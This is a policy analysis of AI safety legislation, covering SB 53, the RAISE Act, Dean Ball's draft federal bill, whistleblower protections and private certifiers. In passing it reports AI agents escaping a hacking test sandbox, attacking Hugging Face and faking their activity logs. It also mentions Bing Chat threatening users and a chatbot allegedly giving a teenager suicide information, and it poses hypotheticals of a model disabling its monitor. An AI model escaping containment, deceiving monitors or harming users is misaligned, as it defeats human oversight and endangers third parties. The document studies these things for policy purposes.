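The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

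OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

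A year earlier, this dispute would have been only about OpenAI's reputation. Under SB 53, it could lead to a lawsuit. But the safety report released with the model included OpenAI's reading of the ambiguous passage, and a court would have to decide how much freedom a company has to interpret its own rules. The dispute also gives every developer a reason to write less specific rules.

### The attack that nobody had to report

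The first serious test of the incident rules came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public knew about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

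Most of the definition did not apply, since there were no reports of deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The clause on deception is harder to rule out. The statute excludes deception of the developer only when the test was designed to elicit that deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. In late August, after the hearing, outside investigators reported that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at monitoring, but the state would still have to show that it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act does not explain how to measure that.

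A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is fair, because an agency that receives too many minor reports might miss a serious one. But the rules depend so heavily on harm already done that they leave out most near misses, from which a government could learn about a danger before anyone dies.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which must cover internal use, so investigators could ask whether OpenAI did so even if it had no duty to report.

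### Can a company comply while saying little?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI called for a federal law that would go further by requiring developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and allowing agencies to set minimum standards.

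The usual reply is that even a thin document is informative, because customers, investors and legislators can judge a company that sets a number against one that offers a vague assurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that a gap shared by every company's framework may mean nobody yet knows how to do the work, which is useful for deciding what to research.

xAI's honesty standard supports this reply. Anyone who read the December framework could see that the company would accept a system that lied in nearly half of the test cases. The June revision shows the limits of the argument, because the number disappeared and readers now have less to criticise. A company that promises little can hardly break its word, whereas OpenAI's fairly specific framework exposed it to an accusation within weeks. SB 53 therefore puts more legal pressure on detailed frameworks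 than on vague ones, and only reputation pushes the other way.

People also can't learn from a thin document what it leaves out. The public does not see the summaries on internal use or individual incident reports, and the duty to report did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

Zhu proposes that a developer list every material change to its commitments and say whether the change strengthens or weakens them. This improvement would fit easily within a light-touch law, and Anthropic's marked-up copies already come close to it. Such a list would not stop a company from lowering its standards, but critics could see that it had done so without comparing two long documents line by line.

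### New York's version, and California's next one

New York's RAISE Act takes the same basic approach as SB 53. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a tougher bill, which, as the Reason Foundation noted, also covered some smaller models that cost as little as $5 million to build and would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no record to compare with California's.

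California may soon move beyond disclosure. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

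The Governor of California published the resulting recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could also order a model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. California's rules will no longer be light-touch if the Legislature adopts all of these measures.

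The Reason Foundation had warned that if SB 53 produced only routine filings, legislators might turn to stricter measures. They may now do so, though mainly because of incidents that companies disclosed voluntarily. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a first step meant to generate evidence for later policy. Scott Singer was the report's lead writer, and Ball was one of its advisers. Ball has proposed the same order for federal law, with disclosure first and binding rules later.

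## Dean Ball's draft federal statute: disclosure first, binding rules later

In October 2025, shortly after California passed SB 53, Ball published a draft federal bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require the largest developers to publish two documents, one on safety and one on how their models should behave, but no one would need permission to train or release a model. Courts would deal with harm under existing law, and states could not impose certain rules on developers for three years.

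### Safety frameworks from the biggest spenders

A developer would have to publish a safety framework once it and its affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 36 months. The framework would cover much the same topics as one under SB 53, including models the developer uses only internally. It would also have to state when the developer would stop training or withhold a model, and name the people responsible.

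SB 53 identifies large developers by computing power and revenue. Ball's bill uses spending instead, so it can cover a company before it has anything to sell. *Be It Enacted*, the post that introduced the bill, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release no product until it has built a superintelligence. Ball wrote that the company was spending large sums but gave no figure. If its spending reached $1 billion over three years, it would have to publish a framework. Without a product it presumably has little revenue, so most of SB 53 probably would not apply to it.

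A company that newly crossed the spending threshold would have 120 days to publish its framework, counted from when the spending appeared in its audited accounts. Since companies usually audit their accounts once a year, more than a year could pass between the spending and publication.

The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, would enforce the bill. It could treat a failure to publish as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek penalties or a court order. It could also write rules on matters such as how to count users and when a modified model needs new tests. The bill would not let it decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

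SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but Ball's draft does not. The commission might still pursue a company that broke a published promise, because deceptive practices are already illegal, but it would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers. That would be difficult to show for Safe Superintelligence, which has no consumers.

### Specifications for popular models

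The second document is a model specification, a statement of how the developer intends its model to behave. Ball would require one from any developer that averaged at least 25 million monthly users in the United States over the past year, if minors might foreseeably use its products. A developer of any size would have to publish one if it makes a language model designed primarily for children.

The specification would list the model's goals, the rules that no customer or user can override, and the order of priority when instructions conflict. An annex on children would state the ages the product is meant for and describe parental controls, test results, and protections against sexual content, self-harm and unlawful contact.

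Without a model's specification, outsiders can't easily tell whether harmful behaviour is a malfunction or the developer's choice. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how to hide an eating disorder, says it is for a story, and gets the advice. If the specification prohibits such advice and no user can override the rule, the model has malfunctioned. If the specification allows it for fiction, the developer chose that behaviour, and parents can object to the choice.

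Ball had made this point a year earlier with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with him about SB 1047. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they argued that researchers could collect cases of unintended behaviour and learn from them, and that more readers would find more mistakes in the specifications. Their main reason was democratic, that people deserve to know what goals and principles developers train AI systems to follow if those systems spread through the economy and government.

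Ball's example for the user threshold is Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. He thought it likely had enough users to have to publish a specification but did not spend enough on research to have to publish a safety framework. He gave no user numbers, and the threshold is high, at roughly one in fourteen people in the country. A companion app with 10 million American teenage users and a modest research budget would not have to publish either document unless its model was designed primarily for children.

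A specification also describes only what the developer wants, and a model may have learned something else in training. This gap is the main worry about loss of control. The 2024 proposal addressed it by calling for companies to publish safety cases, in which they explain why a model will follow its intended principles or at least won't cause a catastrophe. The bill doesn't require safety cases, although a company's framework would have to describe how it assesses the risk of losing control.

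Ball's draft bill would require developers to keep every old version of a specification public, with a list of substantive changes and the reasons for them. Zhu's study of revised safety frameworks suggests that this safeguard is badly needed, but the bill does not require it for safety frameworks themselves.

### What the states would give up

In return for these duties, developers would get a three-year learning period. States could not impose new obligations on how developers build, test or release models in four areas:

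- the use of algorithms to set prices
- discrimination by algorithms
- mandatory disclosure, including labels on AI-generated content
- mental health

States could still regulate people who use AI. For example, a state could restrict how therapists use chatbots with patients, but it could not make a developer retrain its model for that purpose. General laws on fraud, privacy and civil rights would still apply. The restriction on states would expire after three years, but the federal disclosure duties would remain.

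Ball called his choice of subjects imperfect. The ban on disclosure mandates would probably have suspended much of SB 53, although the bill's reference to "new" obligations leaves some doubt about laws already passed. Oddly, a state could apparently still have imposed a much heavier rule than disclosure, such as ordering developers to withhold a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because catastrophic risk is not among the four subjects.

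Ball also conceded the main conceptual objection to preemption, which is that it works best where people agree on the right national policy, and they did not agree on AI. He credited this objection to the legal scholar Charlie Bullock. By June 2026 he viewed the states' role more favorably. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he described the states as laboratories and pointed to the similar disclosure provisions in California, New York and Illinois.

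### The argument for waiting

Ball's case for this order of events has four steps.

1. There is enough evidence that frontier models can help people carry out cyberattacks or misuse synthetic biology to justify modest action. Nobody knows when, how or to what extent the danger will appear.
2. Detailed rules on how to reduce the danger would probably do more harm than good, and a bad rule is hard to undo.
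3. Developers know the most about their models, so the law should make them look for dangers, reduce them and tell the public how.
4. Legislators should wait to write binding rules until they understand the problem better.

Ball explains the standard behind these steps in *How I Approach AI Policy*. He is willing to make personal decisions on a rough guess about the future, but he wants much more confidence before recommending a policy with real drawbacks. Disclosure meets that standard because it imposes little burden, and most frontier developers already write safety frameworks.

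The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom's expert group published in June 2025, took a similar position. The group recommended disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and it warned that early policy choices tend to last. But it counted modeling, history and scientific reasoning as evidence, along with harm that had already occurred. As an example, it noted that people could predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

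Anthropic has also argued that disclosure could show policymakers whether they need further regulation. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in facing disclosure requirements rather than stricter rules, though that does not make its argument wrong.

### How Ball came to accept lawsuits

Ball's bill relies on the common law, which judges develop case by case, and especially on tort, to deal with harm that occurs while legislators wait. Its opening findings describe tort as better suited to AI than fixed regulations or licences, although Ball had argued nearly the opposite six months earlier.

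In his April 2025 *Framework*, Ball wrote that tort law was "ill-suited" to governing frontier development. He imagined a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asked whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone does with it. He also feared that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real safety standards, and that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Writing about the same proposal elsewhere, he called tort liability "a clear and present danger" to frontier developers. He proposed shielding certified companies from lawsuits over misuse.

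In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In *For All Issues So Triable*, Ball cautioned that the complaint was only one side of the story, and he did not judge its merits. But he thought the case showed the tort system "working as designed".

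Ball was struck that the case involved sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. He found no mention of it in the European Union's AI Act, Colorado's AI law, SB 1047 or SB 53. Policy researchers, himself included, had thought far more about engineered viruses than about how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager. Because a lawsuit starts with an actual injury, it can reveal a problem that nobody drafting a statute had thought of.

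This is a smaller reversal than it looks. The *Framework* was mainly about criminals who use a model to hurt other people, whereas the Raine case concerns what a model did to its own user. Ball wrote that he did not have such cases in mind when he criticised tort, and he stood by those criticisms. Still, the October bill contains no liability shield, even for misuse. It would only direct courts to consider how a developer distributed its model and who had real control over the system when the harm occurred. A developer could cite both factors in its defence if someone had downloaded and altered its model. Ball added that liability law might need profound changes in the long run.

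Some legal scholars partly share his new confidence. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who has written with Ball on regulating AI companies, argues that negligence law is a good fit for general-purpose models because it is flexible and takes into account the benefits of a risky activity. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (March 2026) describes several lawsuits over dangerous conversations with chatbots, in which plaintiffs brought claims for negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

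The R Street Institute, from the same broad camp as Ball, is unconvinced. It argues that many companies settle weak claims to avoid the expense of litigation, and that any precedent arrives after the technology has changed. Ball agrees about the speed, writing in a Big Think essay that cases take years to resolve, far longer than AI takes to change. He also acknowledged that liability is a poor deterrent to something like a pandemic, because the damages would bankrupt the company whether they were ten or a thousand times its value.

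### Who produces the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published eight months before Ball's bill, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised calls to wait for evidence before regulating AI. Their targets included Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, substantive rules include ingredient bans, while process rules include nutrition labels. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation but is a reason to introduce process regulation now.

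Ball's bill is almost entirely process regulation, so the disagreement is mostly about how much evidence it would produce. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risk. The bill clearly includes only a handful of them, such as model specifications, plans to reduce risk, and descriptions of security and shutdown procedures. It would not require developers to register their models, hire independent assessors, report how people use released models, or notify the government of incidents by a deadline.

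Nearly all the evidence would come from the developers, who have reasons to be selective. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues point out, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Under Ball's bill, a company's framework would describe how it tests for danger, but the company would not have to publish the results for each new model. SB 53 does require this. The company would also keep the unredacted framework to itself. After three years, Congress might have many plans but little evidence of whether they had worked.

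Liability could make this worse. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may later read the document to a jury. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has some reason not to investigate. Mandatory disclosure weakens this incentive because the company can't leave the record blank. It could also help injured people in court. On the Lawfare podcast in 2024, Ball said published safety plans would help clarify what reasonable care means. A plaintiff could then show that a company had skipped a test that all its competitors ran. Ball's combination of disclosure and tort liability is stronger than either alone, at least for harms a company can afford to pay for.

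### What would count as enough

The bill does not identify any finding that should lead to a binding rule. The learning period would end on a fixed date regardless of what anyone had learned, and Congress would not even have to review the evidence.

When Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024, he publicly committed to changing his position if models learned to reflect on a problem, catch their own mistakes and backtrack. After a few weeks of experiments, he concluded that OpenAI's o1 could do this, which helped persuade him to support SB 53.

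A law could work similarly, and the bill already contains the necessary pieces. It treats the first time a model crosses one of the company's own danger thresholds as a critical safety incident. But the company would only have to describe in its framework how it handles such incidents and whom it tells. In their 2024 article, Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to learn of each major new capability when a lab first observed it, anonymously if necessary. Congress could restore that duty and add a deadline for federal experts to recommend whether to adopt a binding rule.

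Without a trigger of this kind, the first clear evidence may be a disaster. Casper and colleagues compare AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. That record was part of the reason engineers neglected the safety warnings. The best defence of Ball's approach is that he changed his own mind because of o1, although it had hurt nobody. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, if the developer runs them and tells someone who can act.

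Waiting also has political risks. Ball predicted that AI politics would become coarser and more populist as the technology spread. A reader replied under his post that sensible rules might then become harder to pass just as it became clearer what they should contain. Congress could still act during the learning period, but states could not act in the four listed areas. Meanwhile, AI kept advancing, and Anthropic announced Mythos only six months after Ball published his bill.

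The bill also omits protections for whistleblowers, whose evidence Ball and Kokotajlo had considered essential in 2024. They wanted to protect AI company employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law, and suggested starting from the protections in SB 1047. Under Ball's bill, an employee who knew that a published framework was false would have no new protection for saying so.

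## Protection for whistleblowers: the Grassley bill and its weaker rivals

Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger. Ball's draft bill contains none. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had introduced a bill solely on whistleblower protection in May 2025, five months before Ball's draft. California's SB 53 and a later federal draft offer weaker protection.

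### Dangerous but legal

In 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or else lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote with Ball about transparency, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

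California's general whistleblower statute, the most important one for frontier labs, protects only employees who report suspected violations of the law. Federal civil servants are also protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. New York gives private employees similar protection, but most states do not.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around and publicly misrepresents the test results. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but it is doubtful that the company has broken any law before then, so an employee fired for quietly telling a government agency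 might have no remedy. SB 53 has since banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but weak safeguards may still be legal.

### What Grassley's bill would protect

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI
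- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The danger test closes the legal gap. A worker needs only a reasonable belief that the company's conduct fits one of these descriptions, so she would still be protected if she made an honest mistake. She could report it to a supervisor, a colleague with the power to investigate, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress. The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or campaign groups.

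If a company fired a whistleblower, she would complain to the Department of Labor and show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. If the department had not ruled within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal jury. If she won, she would get her job back and double her lost pay, plus interest, damages and legal costs.

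An AI employee fired for whistleblowing may lose more in unvested shares than in pay. An engineer who earns $300,000 and wins her case after a year out of work would receive $600,000 in back pay, twice what she lost. If the firing also cost her $2 million in unvested shares, she might not recover them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by supporters of the bill, note that the case law on such shares is unsettled and ask Congress to mention equity explicitly.

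No contract could waive these rights. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish a worker for a protected report, or force her into private arbitration before she sought relief. But Gitau and colleagues note that the bill would not stop companies from asking people to sign such agreements. A worker who has read her contract but not the statute may therefore stay silent.

### Where the bill stands

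Grassley's bill began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in the Senate. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion in the House. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups endorsed the bill in a letter to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for it. In July 2026, PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill in committee and recorded no hearings.

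In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed defence bill with a Senate committee's version, so the full Senate had apparently not yet voted. If neither Grassley's standalone bill nor the amendment becomes law before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

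### California's narrower version

Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and every employee. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that amendments in the first days of September 2025 narrowed this to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer in another department who discovers the same danger has no protection under this clause.

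The range of reportable dangers is also much narrower than in Grassley's bill. Unless the company has violated SB 53, the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines with a high threshold for casualties or damage. Harm from lawful federal activity does not count, which could matter for military uses of AI.

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophe they foresee, so the newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws is too harsh in listing it as offering no protection before harm occurs. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, told the paper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a danger would cause. The statute requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof, but an employee still has to guess whether a danger is large enough before risking her job.

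SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously, and to send whoever reports a monthly update on any investigation. Grassley's bill lacks this useful feature.

### What happened to the danger test in the House

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, copies most of Grassley's text. But it defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law and leaves out the danger test and the provision on security lapses. Bullock (2026) concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* that the whistleblower section adds little because state laws already protect people who report lawbreaking. He also reported that Trahan's office was open to fixing it.

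The draft may protect slightly more than Bullock allows. It also covers disclosures "under" two paragraphs of the civil service law, one of which contains the "substantial and specific danger" test. A fired engineer could argue that Congress meant to extend that test to her. Her employer would reply that those paragraphs concern government workers, and the answer would be uncertain until a court ruled.

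| | Grassley's bill | SB 53 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees and contractors, current or former | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Same as Grassley's |
| Dangers that break no law | Substantial and specific dangers, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Only dangers from catastrophic risks | None stated outright; the civil service reference may add some |
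| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Court orders and legal fees; no mention of lost equity | Same as Grassley's |
| Confidentiality agreements | Cannot waive the worker's rights | Cannot block a protected report | Same as Grassley's |

In July, Obernolte introduced a successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Commerce Department would set up a confidential channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, but the bill's transparency and verification sections do not ban retaliation. An employee could presumably use the channel, though confidentiality would not help her if her employer worked out who had sent the report. Officials would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to read those from the public.

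### An engineer finds a broken monitor

Suppose a San Francisco developer lets an unreleased model run experiments on the company's servers. An engineer who maintains those servers discovers that the software meant to flag the model's dangerous actions stopped working three weeks ago. The model has internet access, and tests have shown that it can break into other companies' networks. Her manager says the team will fix the monitoring software after the next training run. The company's published safety framework contains no specific promise about monitoring, so the company has broken no law. She tells the Commerce Department, and the company fires her.

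California's general statute does not protect her, because she has not reported a violation. SB 53 probably does not cover her either, because it protects employees who assess risk, and she maintains servers. A colleague on the safety team would meet that requirement, but would still need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic. In New York, she could rely on the state's existing law if she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

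She would have the best chance under Grassley's bill. The test results and the internet connection make the danger fairly specific, whereas a general complaint about poor monitoring might fail. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, but a danger of this kind is harder to call speculative since the attack on Hugging Face.

The company would argue that her manager's promise was an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words about failing to respond because they make the worker prove both the danger and the company's inadequate reaction, and let an employer point to any cosmetic fix. They are right that the words weaken the bill, though the reasonable belief standard helps, because the engineer would only have to prove that she could reasonably think the delay was inadequate.

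Under the June draft, she would have to rely on the uncertain reference to civil service law. The FRONTIER Act's reporting channel would not clearly apply, because a broken monitor is not itself a critical safety incident. For there to be an incident, the model would have to do something, such as escape the company's control.

If the company's framework had promised continuous monitoring, the company would have violated SB 53, and California's general statute would protect the engineer regardless of her job. Specific frameworks therefore protect employees more than vague ones do, which gives companies that want to avoid whistleblower complaints another reason to promise little.

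Even Grassley's bill would protect only the engineer's job and pay. It would not require anyone to repair the monitor. The officials she told could question the company or alert Congress, but they would need some other law to make the company act.

### Why this measure suits the optimists

Bullock and Arnold reported in 2025 that Ball and Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had reacted favourably to whistleblower bills such as SB 53. The version of SB 53 in question predated the September amendments and would have protected whistleblowers more broadly than California law now does. Obernolte, who led the push to override state AI laws, backed Grassley's bill in 2025. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he called protection for people who report AI security flaws "a matter of national security", but his own drafts a year later left out the most important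 part of Grassley's bill.

Such a law is attractive because it adds no duty to AI development. A company can train and release whatever it likes without paperwork or official approval, as long as it does not punish people who make protected reports. It would also strengthen Ball's plan to disclose first and regulate later, because employees could tell Congress what the published documents leave out.

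Grassley's bill would place a small burden on employers. It applies to almost any employer that uses AI, including banks and hospitals, not just frontier developers. Any of them would take a legal risk by firing an underperforming employee who had recently made a complaint.

It is uncertain how many people would come forward. Bullock and Arnold cite the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. This is good evidence that insiders know things even well-equipped regulators miss. But the commission pays for useful tips and Grassley's bill would not, so the figures are little help in predicting how many AI employees would speak up.

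### Trade secrets, vague tests and people who cannot see the danger

AI companies worry that employees will reveal valuable secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. Bullock and Arnold take the concern about secrets seriously, but answer that Grassley's bill protects only reports made inside the company or to officials. It would not protect an engineer who gave the company's training methods to a competitor. Limiting who can receive reports is a better safeguard than SB 53's restriction on who may report, because a safety researcher can leak secrets as easily as a server engineer. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which would revive some of the companies' concern.

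Another objection is that nobody knows what "substantial and specific" means for a technology whose dangers experts dispute. Gitau and colleagues trace the phrase through three decades of cases under the civil service law, and Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Those cases did not involve frontier models, so early whistleblowers would still face some uncertainty. The objection is stronger against the words "appropriately respond", which the bill does not define and which have no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law.

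Grassley's bill may not cover researchers at outside organisations, because they do not work for the developer. These organisations often test models before release, sometimes without a paid contract, and their researchers might notice that a developer had hidden a bad result. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill's protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite the early record of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. The Labor Department's narrow reading of the law contributed to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

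Wider coverage still helps only if a person notices a problem. The engineer could report the broken monitor because she happened to check it. If a model had disabled the monitor and faked its logs, she might have seen nothing wrong, and no whistleblower law would have helped.

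## Private certifiers in exchange for a liability shield: Dean Ball's 2025 proposal

In his April 2025 *Framework*, Ball proposed that government license several private bodies to audit AI developers and write safety standards for them. These outside experts would be paid to look for dangers, whereas whistleblower laws help only when an employee happens to notice one. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get a safe harbor, a legal shield against lawsuits from people hurt when someone else misuses their models. Connecticut has since set up a pilot of a similar scheme, and California enacted its own laws on AI auditors in September 2026.

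### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his design from Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They first described the approach in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), while Clark worked at OpenAI, and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023).

Hadfield and Clark begin by arguing that legislatures and agencies move too slowly, and know too little about AI, to turn a goal such as preventing bioterrorism into technical requirements. Industry bodies have the knowledge, they say, but if those bodies write the rules, private companies end up deciding how much risk the public should accept.

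Their solution splits the work between government and private regulators. Government sets the required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses companies or non-profits that can show their methods achieve that result. Every AI company in the field must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they can't compete on leniency, because government audits their results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

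Hadfield and Clark give the example of red-teaming for frontier models, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. To get a licence, a company would have to convince a panel of experts that its tests gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. The panel would decide what "high confidence" meant and revise its judgement as testing improved.

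The market's main purpose is to attract money and talent. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 estimate that only 2% of AI research concerned safety. If developers had to buy testing, investors would have a reason to fund better tests. A private regulator could also work in several countries, and each would decide whether to license it.

Hadfield described a partial precedent in *Private Governance*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. About five countries, including the United States and Canada, share a list of approved private auditors for medical-device makers, and one audit of a manufacturer's quality controls counts in all of them.

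### How Ball's version would work

Ball's scheme has five main steps.

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private certifiers that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants protection chooses a certifier, which audits it once a year.
4. As long as the developer meets the standards, victims cannot sue it in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
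5. The certifier can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks the standards. The commission, which reviews every certifier periodically, can revoke the licence of one that neglects its job, for example by ignoring violations.

A federal commission would include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and outside members appointed by Congress and the president. It would judge only whether an applicant had the technical ability to do the audits it proposed. Ball would not let the commission write broad rules, because he wants to limit political interference.

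A certifier would examine the whole company instead of approving one model at a time. It might check how well the company's models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, or whether the company monitors for illicit requests. It could also pass safety findings between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared them directly. Some certifiers might specialise, for instance in open-weight models.

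Ball departs from Hadfield and Clark by making the scheme voluntary, so it has to compete with ordinary tort law. He also wouldn't have government set targets at first. The certifiers would decide what an "elevated standard of care" required, and lawmakers could add targets, such as a maximum number of injuries, once they had enough data. This makes the scheme easier to start but leaves private bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, which Hadfield and Clark were trying to avoid.

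Ball expects developers to join because injured people tend to sue whoever has the most money, which makes developers attractive targets. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's models. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, the victim's easiest target would be Anthropic, even if its part in the harm was small.

### What the shield would not cover

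Even a certified developer could still face lawsuits over:

- harm from its own use of a model
- ordinary corporate accidents, such as a fall in its offices
- violations of statutes, including civil rights, consumer protection and environmental laws
- reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour

The exception for a developer's own use would apply to the company with the broken monitor. If its unreleased model broke into another firm's network while running experiments on the company's servers, that firm could sue even if the developer had a certificate. If a criminal used a released model for the same break-in, the shield would block the lawsuit against the developer. The exception would also determine who pays when a model escapes from a developer's test, as happened in 2026.

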